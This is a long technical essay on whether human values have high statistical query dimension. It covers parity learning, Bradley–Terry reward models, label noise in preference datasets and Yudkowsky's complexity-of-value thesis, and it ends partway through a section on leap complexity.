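# Do Human Values Have High Statistical Query Dimension?

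## What makes some functions almost impossible to learn from averages?

Statistical query dimension measures how hard a family of rules is to learn from averages. It comes from computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a program needs to learn a rule from examples. The averages can be the share of examples with a given property, or the strength of the link between a label and one feature of the input. A feature is a property of a situation or an answer that the program can detect, usually as present or absent. For some families of rules, nearly every average comes out the same whichever rule produced the labels. Those families have a high statistical query dimension, and a program that learns from averages has almost no information to distinguish one rule from another.

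This matters for human values because developers train AI systems on human judgements using gradient descent, which works from averages. If individual features each predict approval, gradient descent can learn them one at a time. If approval instead depends on combinations of features that predict nothing on their own, training may need an enormous amount of data, even with a network large enough to represent the right answer exactly.

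### How a reward model learns

Most of that training goes through a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual construction, in which engineers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and training adjusts the network's weights until the picked answers tend to score higher. Developers then train a second model to produce answers with high scores, so its target lacks anything the reward model failed to learn from the comparisons.

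The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Write $\Delta$ for the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and $y$ for the annotator's choice, $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B. The reward model's probability that the annotator picks A is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how a small change would alter the loss, averages this over a batch of comparisons, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With this particular loss the average splits in two:

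$$-\nabla L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\nabla\Delta\,] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\nabla\Delta\big]$$

The second term does not contain $y$, so a program could compute it without annotators. People's choices affect a training step only through the first term, which is the average product of the choice and some function of the two answers, or in other words a correlation.

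### Queries and tolerance

Michael Kearns formalized learning from averages in 1998, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the work that followed. In his model, the learner sees no individual examples. It submits a statistical query, which is a function $q(x,y)$ of an input and its label with values between $-1$ and $1$, together with a tolerance $t$. It then receives a number within $t$ of the true average of $q$, possibly the least helpful number in that range.

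Tolerance stands in for sample size. An average over $m$ examples typically misses the true value by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a tolerance of $t$ corresponds to roughly $1/t^2$ examples, or 10,000 for $t = 0.01$. The theory doesn't allow extremely small tolerances because they would require too many examples. A tolerance of $2^{-100}$, for instance, would require around $10^{60}$.

A correlational statistical query is narrower: it is limited to the average of $y\,h(x)$ for some chosen function $h$, which measures how strongly the label correlates with $h$. When the distribution of inputs is known, correlational queries are almost as powerful as general ones, because any statistical query can be split into two correlational queries and two that don't involve the labels. The reward model's gradient above is an example of this split.

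A gradient step is nearly a set of statistical queries, one per weight. The difference is that real training uses small batches, which can carry exact information about individual examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attaches this caveat to every lower bound of this type. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed how the difference depends on batch size and gradient precision. If the computer rounds gradients to the nearest $\rho$ and each batch holds $b$ examples, training is no more powerful than statistical queries once $b$ is well above $\log(n)/\rho^2$, where $n$ is the number of input features. Below $b = 1/(8\rho)$, there exist networks whose training can imitate any algorithm that uses raw examples. With $\rho = 0.001$ and 100 features, those limits are about 4.6 million and 125, so neither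 theorem applies to a batch of 256. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, call such networks contrived, since their starting weights make them run a general-purpose computer program. For an ordinary network with random starting weights, the statistical query model is a good approximation but not an exact description.

### Parity

Whether a guest has dressed properly depends on two features, whether the occasion is formal and whether the clothes are. A dinner jacket suits a gala and shorts suit a barbecue, but not the reverse. The outfit is wrong when exactly one of the two features is present, and right otherwise. This rule is exclusive-or (XOR), up to swapping the labels "right" and "wrong". XOR is the smallest interesting case of a parity, a function that indicates whether an odd or even number of selected features are present.

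Now suppose that half of all occasions and half of all outfits are formal, and that the two are independent. Half of formal outfits are right, and so are half of informal outfits. The same holds for formal and informal occasions. Neither feature has a main effect (the part of a judgement that one feature predicts by itself, averaged over the others). The judgement depends entirely on the interaction between them. Someone who tabulated approval for ten thousand outfits without recording the occasion would conclude that clothes don't affect approval.

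For the general case, code each feature as $+1$ or $-1$. The parity over a set $S$ of features is their product,

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

and flipping any one of them flips the label. A sparse parity selects a small unknown set of $k$ features out of $n$. What makes it nasty is the absence of partial credit. Take a learner that has found nine of ten relevant features and tests the parity over those nine. The correlation with the label is zero, exactly as it would be for nine irrelevant ones. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, make the same point: a guess gets useful feedback only if it is entirely correct. (Targets with a staircase structure, whose complex terms extend simpler ones that also predict the label, do give partial credit.)

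### The counting argument

In the product of two different parities, every feature in both sets appears twice and cancels, since $(+1)^2 = (-1)^2 = 1$. This leaves the parity over the features in only one set, and there is at least one such feature because the sets differ. If the inputs are uniform, meaning every combination of features is equally common, the leftover parity is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so it averages to zero. Any two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

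It helps to picture functions as arrows in a space with one dimension per possible input. Parities are then arrows of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and correlation is how far one arrow extends along another. The function $h$ in a correlational query has values between $-1$ and $1$, so its arrow has length at most 1. By Pythagoras, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to no more than 1. If $m$ of the parities have a correlation with $h$ of size $t$ or more, then $m t^2 \le 1$, and so

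$$m \le 1/t^2.$$

A query function $h$ can correlate perfectly with one parity, or at 0.01 with each of 10,000 parities, but its squared correlations with all the parities can sum to at most 1. Blum (2022) explains the consequence in the lecture slides *Characterizing SQ-learnability*. Unless the true parity is one of the few whose correlation with $h$ reaches the tolerance $t$, zero is a valid answer to the query. That answer rules out at most $1/t^2$ candidates, so a learner that starts with $M$ candidates needs about $M t^2$ queries.

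At $t = 0.01$ the numbers come out as follows.

| Features to choose from | Features combined | Candidate parities | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | about 17 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | about 7,500 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | about 1.7 billion |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | about 17 million |

The last row shows that the size of the pool of possible features matters as much as the number of features a judgement combines, which is what people tend to think about when they discuss the complexity of values. Three features out of 10,000 are over two thousand times harder to find than five out of 100, and going from 100 to 10,000 features multiplies the work for a three-way parity by about a million. A judgement that depends on only three features can therefore still be hard to learn if the pool is large.

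These counts are lower bounds because they assume that every query tests 10,000 new candidates, the most any query could. They also count queries rather than training steps. A network with a billion weights makes a billion queries per step, so by this count alone it could get through the five-feature row in one step. That would require the candidates to be divided neatly among the weights, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this. Estimates of the number of steps are much higher. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded width and depth, with rotationally symmetric random starting weights, need on the order of $n^{k-1}$ gradient steps. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps for three features out of 100, a hundred million for three out of 10,000, and $10^{18}$ for ten out of 100. Theorists have proved the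 conjecture only under particular assumptions, such as gradient descent on exact averages with added noise.

### From parities to statistical query dimension

The count relies only on there being many parities and on their being uncorrelated. The statistical query dimension of a class of functions, for a given distribution of inputs, is the size of the largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class. More exactly, it is the largest $d$ for which the class contains $d$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/d$ in size. The class of all parities on $n$ features has dimension $2^n$. For parities over exactly $k$ features, the dimension equals the number of candidates, so the third column of the table lists statistical query dimensions. Reyzin gives the general theorem that a learner whose tolerances never go below $t$ must make at least $(dt^2-1)/2$ queries. This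 bound holds for every kind of statistical query but is about half the simple count, so the first row drops from 17 queries to 8.

Statistical query dimension is a property of a class of candidate functions, not of a single function, because a program can trivially learn any single function by always outputting it.

A low dimension $d$ guarantees weak learning, which means doing slightly better than chance. The learner can take a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and query the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must exceed $1/d$, because otherwise the target could join the set and make it larger. Strong learning, which means reaching any desired accuracy, can still be hard. Reyzin's example is a rule that returns "yes" whenever one feature is present and otherwise follows an unknown parity of the rest. Always answering "yes" is right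 75% of the time, so the dimension is tiny and weak learning is easy, but getting much beyond 75% requires finding the parity. A model could predict human comparisons with respectable accuracy even if the target had this structure.

This difficulty depends on the inputs being uniform. In the guest example, if nine occasions in ten are informal, shorts are right nine times in ten, and a plain average picks that up. If each feature is present three times in four, a single relevant feature correlates with a three-way parity at about 0.19 after subtracting what the base rates produce. That is easy to detect. For a ten-way parity the same figure is about 0.0015, well below a tolerance of 0.01. Uneven inputs therefore make small parities detectable but help little with large ones. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved a version of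 this for networks. They assumed that every relevant pattern in the input correlates somewhat with the label, and showed that gradient descent on a two-layer network then learns a family of rules that includes parities. When they replaced those inputs with uniform ones, no efficient statistical query algorithm could learn the family even weakly. Real prompts and answers are not uniform, so the table describes the bad case.

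### Solving for the parity directly, and why noise prevents it

The difficulty does not come from a shortage of information. Picking one candidate out of $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ takes about 44 bits, and every label supplies up to one bit, so a few dozen examples pin down a ten-way parity in principle. There is even a fast way of extracting it. Write the features as 0s and 1s, and let $c_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ belongs to the secret set and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then reads

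$$c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + \dots + c_n z_n = b \pmod 2,$$

a linear equation in the unknown $c$'s. With slightly more than 100 examples for 100 features, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove unknowns, returns the answer in a fraction of a second. It uses each example exactly and averages nothing.

Solving a system of equations built from labels has no tolerance for mistakes. One wrong label is one false equation, and adding equations together spreads the error through the whole system. Human preference labels always contain some errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people relabel a set of comparisons without help from language models, and the new labels matched the original human ones only 76 to 81% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used automatic flagging to roughly estimate the share of bad labels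 at 1.44% in the public data set PKU-SafeRLHF and 38.97% in HH-RLHF. A label that reflects different tastes disrupts the equations as much as a careless one, and much of the noise isn't carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of examples in two well-known preference sets show disagreement, and that less than a quarter of those cases are pure annotation error.

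Suppose the errors are independent. At the PKU-SafeRLHF error rate, a draw of 100 labels has no errors about one time in four, so a solver could keep drawing until the equations were consistent. At the HH-RLHF rate, an error-free draw happens about once in $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries. With 10,000 features, the chance is one in $10^{63}$ even at the lower PKU-SafeRLHF rate.

The remaining method is to test every candidate and keep the one that fits best. It tolerates noise, but the work grows with the number of candidates. The best-known improvement for general parities, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, still takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Barak and colleagues report the common belief that any method needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps to learn noisy sparse parities, even when the noise is very low. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers trust it enough to base encryption schemes on it. The belief also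 concerns random errors, whereas human disagreement is concentrated on ambiguous prompts. If a developer could identify and remove those prompts, methods that fail under noise might become partly usable again.

Averages hold up well under noise. If a fifth of labels flip at random, every correlation shrinks to 60% of its size, and the learner needs almost three times as many examples to measure it. Kearns proved that anything efficiently learnable from statistical queries remains learnable with random label noise. Averaging helps a reward model cope with disagreement among annotators, but it also prevents the model from detecting a parity.

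### What networks do on sparse parities

For small $n$ and $k$, the theory predicts that learning is slow but possible, and experiments agree. In 2022 Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random trials. The error typically stayed at chance for most of the run and then fell sharply. They attribute this to a slightly larger component of the gradient along the relevant features, which is present from the start and which training amplifies long before the error falls. Blind search doesn't fit the results, because it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million trials did. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$, so the networks came close to the statistical query limit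 without beating it. At larger $n$ the growth got steeper.

Large parities are harder to learn. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that noisy gradient descent cannot learn general parities in a polynomial number of steps. It also reports an experiment in which a randomly initialised network failed to learn parity labels for images.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) is the most extensive recent test, with over 50,000 training runs. Half of the input features were relevant, which is a harder setting than four out of 30. A plain multilayer network reliably learned parities on 16 features from 8,000 examples, and on 22 features from 80,000. A Transformer, the architecture behind language models, also learned parities on 16 features from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. Given 80,000 examples of an 18-feature parity and the same 10,000 steps,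 it could not fit even its training set (50.6% accuracy). Given fresh examples at every step, it failed on anything above 10 features. Paren attributes this to speed of optimisation. The evidence supports that explanation, because 80,000 examples gave perfect accuracy at 18 features when the number of steps grew along with the data. Both architectures did worse when some labels were wrong. The multilayer network often memorised the wrong labels, while the Transformer coped better with noise but worse with additional features.

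*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the features rather than the labels, using parities of four features out of 20. Many runs failed, though Transformers succeeded more often than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. With a parity, misread features are as bad as wrong labels, and errors become more likely as the parity includes more features. If each feature has a 5% chance of being misread, a parity of four features is wrong 17% of the time and a parity of ten is wrong 33% of the time.

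Researchers still work with small instances. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests up to two features out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tests three out of 40. Among these recent experiments, the largest search that reliably succeeded is Paren's 22-feature parity, with 705,432 candidates. Choosing three features out of 10,000 gives over 200,000 times as many candidates. Any claim about a target of that size therefore depends on the theory and on a growth rate that was already getting worse in the 2022 runs.

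## Can one fixed goal be hard in this sense?

Statistical query dimension is a property of a class of functions, but "human values" names one target, or a vague handful. So "human values have high statistical query dimension" is not a definite claim until someone specifies the class, which should contain every function that could be the target as far as the learner knows. There are several ways to choose this class, and they give very different answers.

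### Whose values make up the class?

The widest class we could choose contains every goal an agent could have. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. This class contains all the parities, and adding members to a class never lowers its dimension, so its dimension is enormous. But the dimension would be the same if people cared only about keeping warm, so we can't learn anything about human values from it.

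The same problem comes up for networks. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that any family of networks that can represent every parity contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. Networks still learn practical tasks well, so those tasks must have some property that the worst targets lack. It is an open question whether human approval also has that property.

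The narrowest choice is the value systems of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Even if no two people's values were correlated, the dimension would be eight billion, and at a tolerance of 0.01 the counting argument would require about 800,000 queries, roughly two thousand times fewer than for a ten-way parity over 100 features. Real people agree far more than that. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 relabelling, new annotators matched the original labels at least 76% of the time, which is a correlation of at least 0.52. Two functions count as nearly uncorrelated only if their correlation is at most 1/2, so a class whose members all agree that often has dimension 1.

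That number is less reassuring than it looks. A low dimension guarantees only weak learning, and the agreement might come from a part everyone shares, such as preferring a relevant answer to gibberish. The rest could be uncorrelated between people or cultures. The count also assumes the learner starts with a list of all eight billion value systems, which no developer has.

### The class that symmetry creates

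In a fully connected neural network, every input feeds every neuron of the first layer. If all the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, nothing about the network initially distinguishes feature 3 from feature 58. If someone shuffled the columns of the training data, training would go exactly as before, on average over starting weights, except that the features would be renamed.

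*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) turns this into a lower bound for single targets. If such a network can learn a rule $f$, it can also learn every rule obtained from $f$ by shuffling the features, because the shuffled problem is equivalent for the network. These rules together form the orbit of $f$. A parity over features 3, 17 and 41 out of 100 is one fixed function, but its orbit contains all 161,700 three-way parities. The network can therefore learn this parity only if it can learn all the others too, even when the developer wants only this one.

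Their measure of difficulty is the largest average squared correlation that any single function $h$ can have with the members of the orbit:

$$C = \sup_{\|h\|=1}\ \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(g(x))\,h(x)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $g$ runs over the shuffles. For a parity over $k$ of $n$ features, $C$ is one divided by the number of candidates, for the same reason as in the counting argument. The theorem covers gradient descent with noise added at each step. If the step size, the noise and the cap on gradient size stay fixed, the number of steps needed to beat a trivial guess grows at least in proportion to $1/C$.

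For uniform inputs, they also characterise exactly which targets a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights can weakly learn. The target must correlate noticeably with a parity over either a few features (or just one) or all but a few. Two layers are enough to weakly learn any such target, and adding more layers doesn't make other targets weakly learnable.

A target can be hard to learn even if it involves no secret set of features. One simple example is the remainder when the sum of all the features, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, is divided by eight. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights can't learn this rule efficiently from noisy labels, provided noisy parities are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe. Because the starting weights are symmetric under swapping $+1$ and $-1$, a network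 that could learn the rule could also learn it after someone had swapped the codes for an unknown set of features, and that problem is as hard as learning a noisy parity.

These theorems require the distribution of inputs to have the same symmetry as the network. Abbe and Boix-Adserà concede that real data seldom has it. In a preference dataset, "the answer is polite" and "the answer contains a numbered list" occur at different rates and alongside different features, so swapping them changes the distribution. A pretrained language model is not symmetric either, because pretraining has given its features different roles. The orbit is therefore a poor model of how a reward model learns, although it is reasonable for an untrained network whose input features are interchangeable.

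### What the starting weights already compute

Some targets are hard for reasons other than the size of their orbit. The full parity, which multiplies all $n$ features together, stays the same however the features are shuffled, so its orbit has one member. A statistical query learner can therefore output it without making any queries, but networks that start from ordinary random weights fail to learn it in practice.

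Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, proposed comparing the target with the network itself. For each neuron, they take the squared correlation between the target and the neuron's output before training, averaged over random starting weights. The largest of these averages is the initial alignment. They proved that if it is negligible, noisy gradient descent cannot weakly learn the target in polynomial time once enough irrelevant features are added to the input, for instance when a rule on 100 features is given 1,000. Anyone with labelled examples can estimate the initial alignment by simulation, without knowing the target. Their proof still relies on orbits, so the full parity remained open.

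Shoshani and Shamir closed that gap for one simple setting. They trained a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights, using a correlation loss and added noise. For any fixed parity that is large enough, including the parity over all features, the network's advantage over guessing stays exponentially small unless the number of steps is exponential in the size of the parity. A neuron with random weights divides the inputs into two halves, and the correlation between that division and a parity over 100 features is typically below one in 100,000. The gradient is therefore also tiny, and the weights move at random.

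The theorem proves that a fixed function can be hard, but it is limited evidence about realistic goals. With 1,000 neurons, 3,000 features, unit noise and a million steps, its conditions hold only for parities over about 2,200 features or more, so it doesn't cover an interaction among ten features. The noise at each step is also as large as the starting weights.

Furman and colleagues found a geometric version of the same flatness in tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent any parity. These networks have no bad local minima among solutions of smallest norm. But near a half-learned parity on $n$ features, moving the weights a small distance $d$ lowers the loss by at most on the order of $d^{n/2}$. With 20 features, moving them by 0.1 would lower the loss by roughly one part in ten billion.

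The choice of starting weights can reverse the result. If every weight on a neuron is $+1$ or $-1$, the neuron takes a majority vote with some of the votes flipped, and its correlation with the full parity of 100 features is a few hundredths, which is small but easy to detect. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer network with such weights learns the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps, while the same network with Gaussian weights does no better than guessing. They also trained a larger network on 50 features. It learned the parity from $\pm1$ weights, learned something when they added a little noise to the weights, and failed when they added more. It also failed with starting weights drawn from $\{-2,-1,1,2\}$ and with $\pm1$ weights when some were set to zero. Success therefore depends on the starting weights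 happening to suit this target.

The 2025 paper also introduces a measure that transfers more easily to reward models. Abbe and colleagues compute the average gradient on the true labels, subtract the average gradient on coin-flip labels, and take the squared length of the difference, averaged over starting weights. If this gradient alignment is at most $\varepsilon$, and stays there when random noise perturbs the weights, accuracy after $T$ steps is at most

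$$\tfrac12 + \frac{T\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the noise level. With $T = 1{,}000$, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, that is 55%. The result holds for any yes/no target and any distribution of inputs, though only for a correlation loss.

For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the part of the gradient that doesn't contain the annotator's choice $y$ is the same for real and random labels, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla\Delta]$. A developer could measure this at the start of preference training. A near-zero value for some type of comparison would suggest that the model may not learn it, but wouldn't prove this, because the theorem doesn't cover this loss or pretrained weights.

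The impossibility theorems about symmetry and starting weights, except the one about remainders, all assume artificially added noise. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) avoid this assumption in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They study targets that depend on a few directions in a high-dimensional input, and show that plain stochastic gradient descent, using one example at a time, behaves much like a random walk when the signal is weak. The first layer then fails to line up with the relevant directions for a very long time. As a result, a standard two-layer network can't learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous analogues of parities, from a polynomial number of examples. They also list problems where statistical query bounds overstate the difficulty of ordinary training, because the real noise in a gradient isn't adversarial. Both findings suggest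 that the signal a particular network receives is a better measure of hardness than the number of functions in a class.

### Inputs and features

All of these definitions average over inputs, so the answer depends on the distribution. For example, in a parity of ten independent features, if one feature is present half the time and the other nine are each present only 1% of the time, the common feature alone predicts the label 92% of the time. A rule could therefore look like a simple preference across a million everyday requests but be a hard parity on a set of cases where the usually rare features appear often.

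The choice of features also affects how hard a goal is to learn, though less obviously. In the example of the guest's outfit, approval was an exclusive-or of formal clothes and a formal occasion. Suppose the learner instead receives the same information as the features "the occasion is formal" and "the clothes match the occasion". Approval is now a single feature, and the formality of the clothes is an exclusive-or of the two.

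Such a recoding leaves the correlation between any two fixed functions unchanged, so it doesn't change the dimension of a class defined by listing its functions. But it does change which functions belong to a class described by features, such as "rules that combine three features", as well as the orbit of a target and the starting alignment. Hiding a feature from the learner can change any of these quantities, because judgements that depended on that feature then look like noise.

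The starting list of features also doesn't fully determine how hard a goal is to learn. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) concerns dimension complexity, roughly the number of fixed features a linear rule needs to reproduce every function in a class. In its construction, a single gradient step on the hidden layer produces the features the output layer needs, so a large dimension complexity doesn't by itself mean slow training. This helps only when the first step has a signal to follow, and a large parity on uniform inputs doesn't provide one.

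### Complexity of value is a different property

People who call human values complex usually mean that they take a long description to specify. In *Complexity of value*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. He holds that an AI that must act well "without further looking at humans" would need goals containing a large amount of information. To make this intuitive, he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another.

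The thesis rests on three further claims: value consists of many independent facts, it doesn't compress into a simple principle, and it is fragile. To support the second, Yudkowsky notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. (The true share is below one in $10^{23}$, since ten bytes are 80 bits.) But human values are not a randomly chosen string, so this supports little more than a default expectation that they don't compress. Fragility means that a system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. *Complexity of value*, an older LessWrong wiki entry, compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly.

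Neither of the first two claims determines whether averages reveal the target. For example, a parity over ten of 1,000 features takes only about 78 bits to specify, because there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten. But a learner needs at least $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ queries at a tolerance of 0.01 to find it on uniform inputs.

A rule could approve whenever a weighted sum of 1,000 features is positive, with an arbitrary eight-bit weight on each feature. Stating this rule takes about 8,000 bits, which equals Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes. But each feature's correlation with approval is roughly proportional to its weight, and typically about 0.025 in size, so the learner can ask for 1,000 averages, one per feature, and use the answers as weights. Mistakes in one weight don't interfere with learning the others. On uniform inputs, 10,000 yes/no labels give about 88% accuracy and 100,000 give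 about 96%.

The table adds two more rules, so that each length appears with each difficulty.

| Rule on 1,000 features | Bits to state | Averages needed at a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 10 | at most 1,000 |
| Parity over ten features | 78 | at least 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Weighted sum of all features | 8,000 | 1,000, for rough accuracy |
| Weighted sum of 100 ten-way parities | about 8,600 | more than 10¹⁵ |

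So complexity of value in Yudkowsky's sense neither implies nor excludes a high statistical query dimension. He writes that specifying worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as hand-coding a rule that recognises cats. That comparison fits the easy case, because networks learn to recognise cats from labelled pictures.

Fragility is more relevant, because a parity is extremely fragile. Knowing nine of its ten features is worth nothing. A weighted sum isn't fragile. A system that maximised one while ignoring 50 of the 1,000 features would still get about 95% of the available value, if the ignored features came out at random. So if Yudkowsky is right about fragility, human values are not a plain weighted sum, but they needn't be a parity either. Suppose an outcome is good only if all ten of its ingredients are present, and each is present 90% of the time. Leaving out any ingredient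 destroys all the value, but each one is easy to detect, since people approve 39% of the outcomes that contain it and none that lack it.

When Yudkowsky discusses learning from examples, he worries that labelled data may not include the cases needed to settle every part of the specification, and that leaving even 50 bytes ambiguous could be disastrous. More varied data would solve that problem, but a parity function stays hard to learn even when the examples are enough to identify it.

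The remaining question is whether an important part of human judgement depends on a combination of features but is almost uncorrelated with each feature alone and with every smaller combination. If so, a learner would get almost no signal until it had found the whole combination. The features here are those the learner has when preference training begins, and the correlations are measured over the situations that people actually judge. The relevant class then consists of all rules of the same form, with other features from the learner's list substituted in. The question is about only part of human judgement because the rest may well be easy to learn.

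## Does a compositional goal have to be an easy one?

People seem to build their judgements out of parts, which is one reason to doubt that human judgement contains anything like a large parity. Someone deciding whether a landlord treated a tenant badly might ask whether the landlord broke a promise and whether the tenant had anywhere else to go, and each of these questions depends on a few simpler facts. Deep neural networks also build complicated features out of simple ones, layer by layer. This similarity suggests that a compositional goal, meaning one built from parts in this way, might be easy for a network to learn, but it doesn't guarantee it.

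*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to support this. It calls a function compositionally sparse if the function can be computed by combining small functions, each with at most some fixed number of inputs, whose number grows only polynomially with the number of features. According to the theorem, which Poggio and Fraser conjectured in 2024, every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. The short proof converts a computation of $T$ steps into an equivalent circuit of roughly $T\log T$ logic gates, then replaces any gate that has $k$ inputs with a tree of $k-1$ two-input gates. The resulting circuit has polynomial size, and each of its gates takes at most two inputs.

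People reach many moral verdicts within seconds, so the theorem presumably covers those verdicts. But it also covers parity. A circuit can compute the parity of 100 features by taking the exclusive-or of the features in pairs, then of the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, which takes 99 gates in seven layers. Ciphers are compositionally sparse too, because they must be quick to compute to be useful. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published a hardness result in 1986: if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit up to a certain polynomial size from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite this result and accept that compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee learning.

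Compositional sparsity guarantees a compact representation. For a compositionally sparse function of ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the bound is on the order of ten billion parameters for a network with one hidden layer, but only a thousand for a deep network whose connections match the function. Depth can therefore greatly reduce the number of parameters, but training still has to find the right values for them.

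### Parts that predict the whole

Consider 27 features in nine small groups of three, with the small groups arranged in three larger groups. One rule takes the majority within each small group, then the majority of the three results in each larger group, and finally the majority of those three results, which is the verdict. On uniform inputs, each feature has a correlation of 1/2 with its small group's majority, and the correlation halves again at each level, so every feature has a correlation of 1/8 with the verdict. A learner can detect that with a few hundred examples. Each small group's majority has a correlation of 1/4 with the verdict, so a network that has learned even one group already makes better predictions.

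If every vote in the same tree is replaced with a parity of three, the verdict becomes the parity of all 27 features. No feature correlates with it, and neither does the result of any group, small or large. A network could compute all nine small groups correctly and still predict no better than chance until it combined them in the right way. The two rules have the same number of parts and the same connections, so the difference in difficulty comes from whether the parts predict the verdict, not from compositional structure.

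Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that some crude signal of this kind is necessary. An efficient statistical query learner can do slightly better than chance on a class of functions if and only if there is a single fixed list of features, polynomial in length, such that for each function in the class, some weighted sum of those features does slightly better than chance. Such a list exists for three-way parities over 100 input features, because it can contain all 161,700 three-way products, but no list of polynomial length works for the class of parities of every size.

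They also have a theorem about gradient descent itself. Suppose no three-layer network, however wide, can predict a target even slightly better than chance. Then gradient descent on a deeper network makes almost no progress, even when the deeper network can represent the target exactly. Their example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ stripes with alternating labels. A network with $n$ layers can represent these stripes, so about 30 layers are enough for a billion of them, but the gradient is so small that a computer would effectively round it to zero.

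This theorem assumes exact gradients, uniform inputs, smooth activations and a fixed number of inputs. The width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a target with hundreds of them would have to be extraordinarily jagged for the theorem to apply. A target can also be hard to learn even if a shallow network can approximate it, as with parities, which a two-layer network can compute. The condition on fixed lists of features is more useful here. It implies that if a statistical query learner can make any progress on a class of possible goals, then for each goal some weighted sum of the same fixed features does a little better than chance. This is only weak learning, which is possible for a rule with rare exceptions even if nothing predicts the exceptions.

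### Staircases and leaps

A target can contain a complicated interaction and still be easy, provided simpler terms lead up to it. Compare two scores on 1,000 features, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$:

$$f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = x_1x_2x_3.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ contain the same three-way interaction. For $f$, a learner can test the 1,000 single features to find $x_1$, then multiply $x_1$ by each of the other 999 features to find $x_1x_2$, then multiply $x_1x_2$ by each of the remaining 998 to find $x_1x_2x_3$. This takes 2,997 tests. For $g$, every single feature and every pair has zero correlation with the score, so a learner that tests one product at a time may have to go through all 166 million triples. The stepwise search for $f$ still works if annotators report only whether the score is positive, because the yes/no version of $f$ has a correlation of 1/2 with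 each of its three terms.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced a measure of this difference in 2023, called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of features and order the products so that the largest number of new features any product adds is as small as possible. That number is the leap. They conjectured that ordinary training of a fully connected network takes $n$ steps when the leap is one or two, and $n^{\text{leap}-1}$ steps when it is larger, ignoring constants and logarithms.

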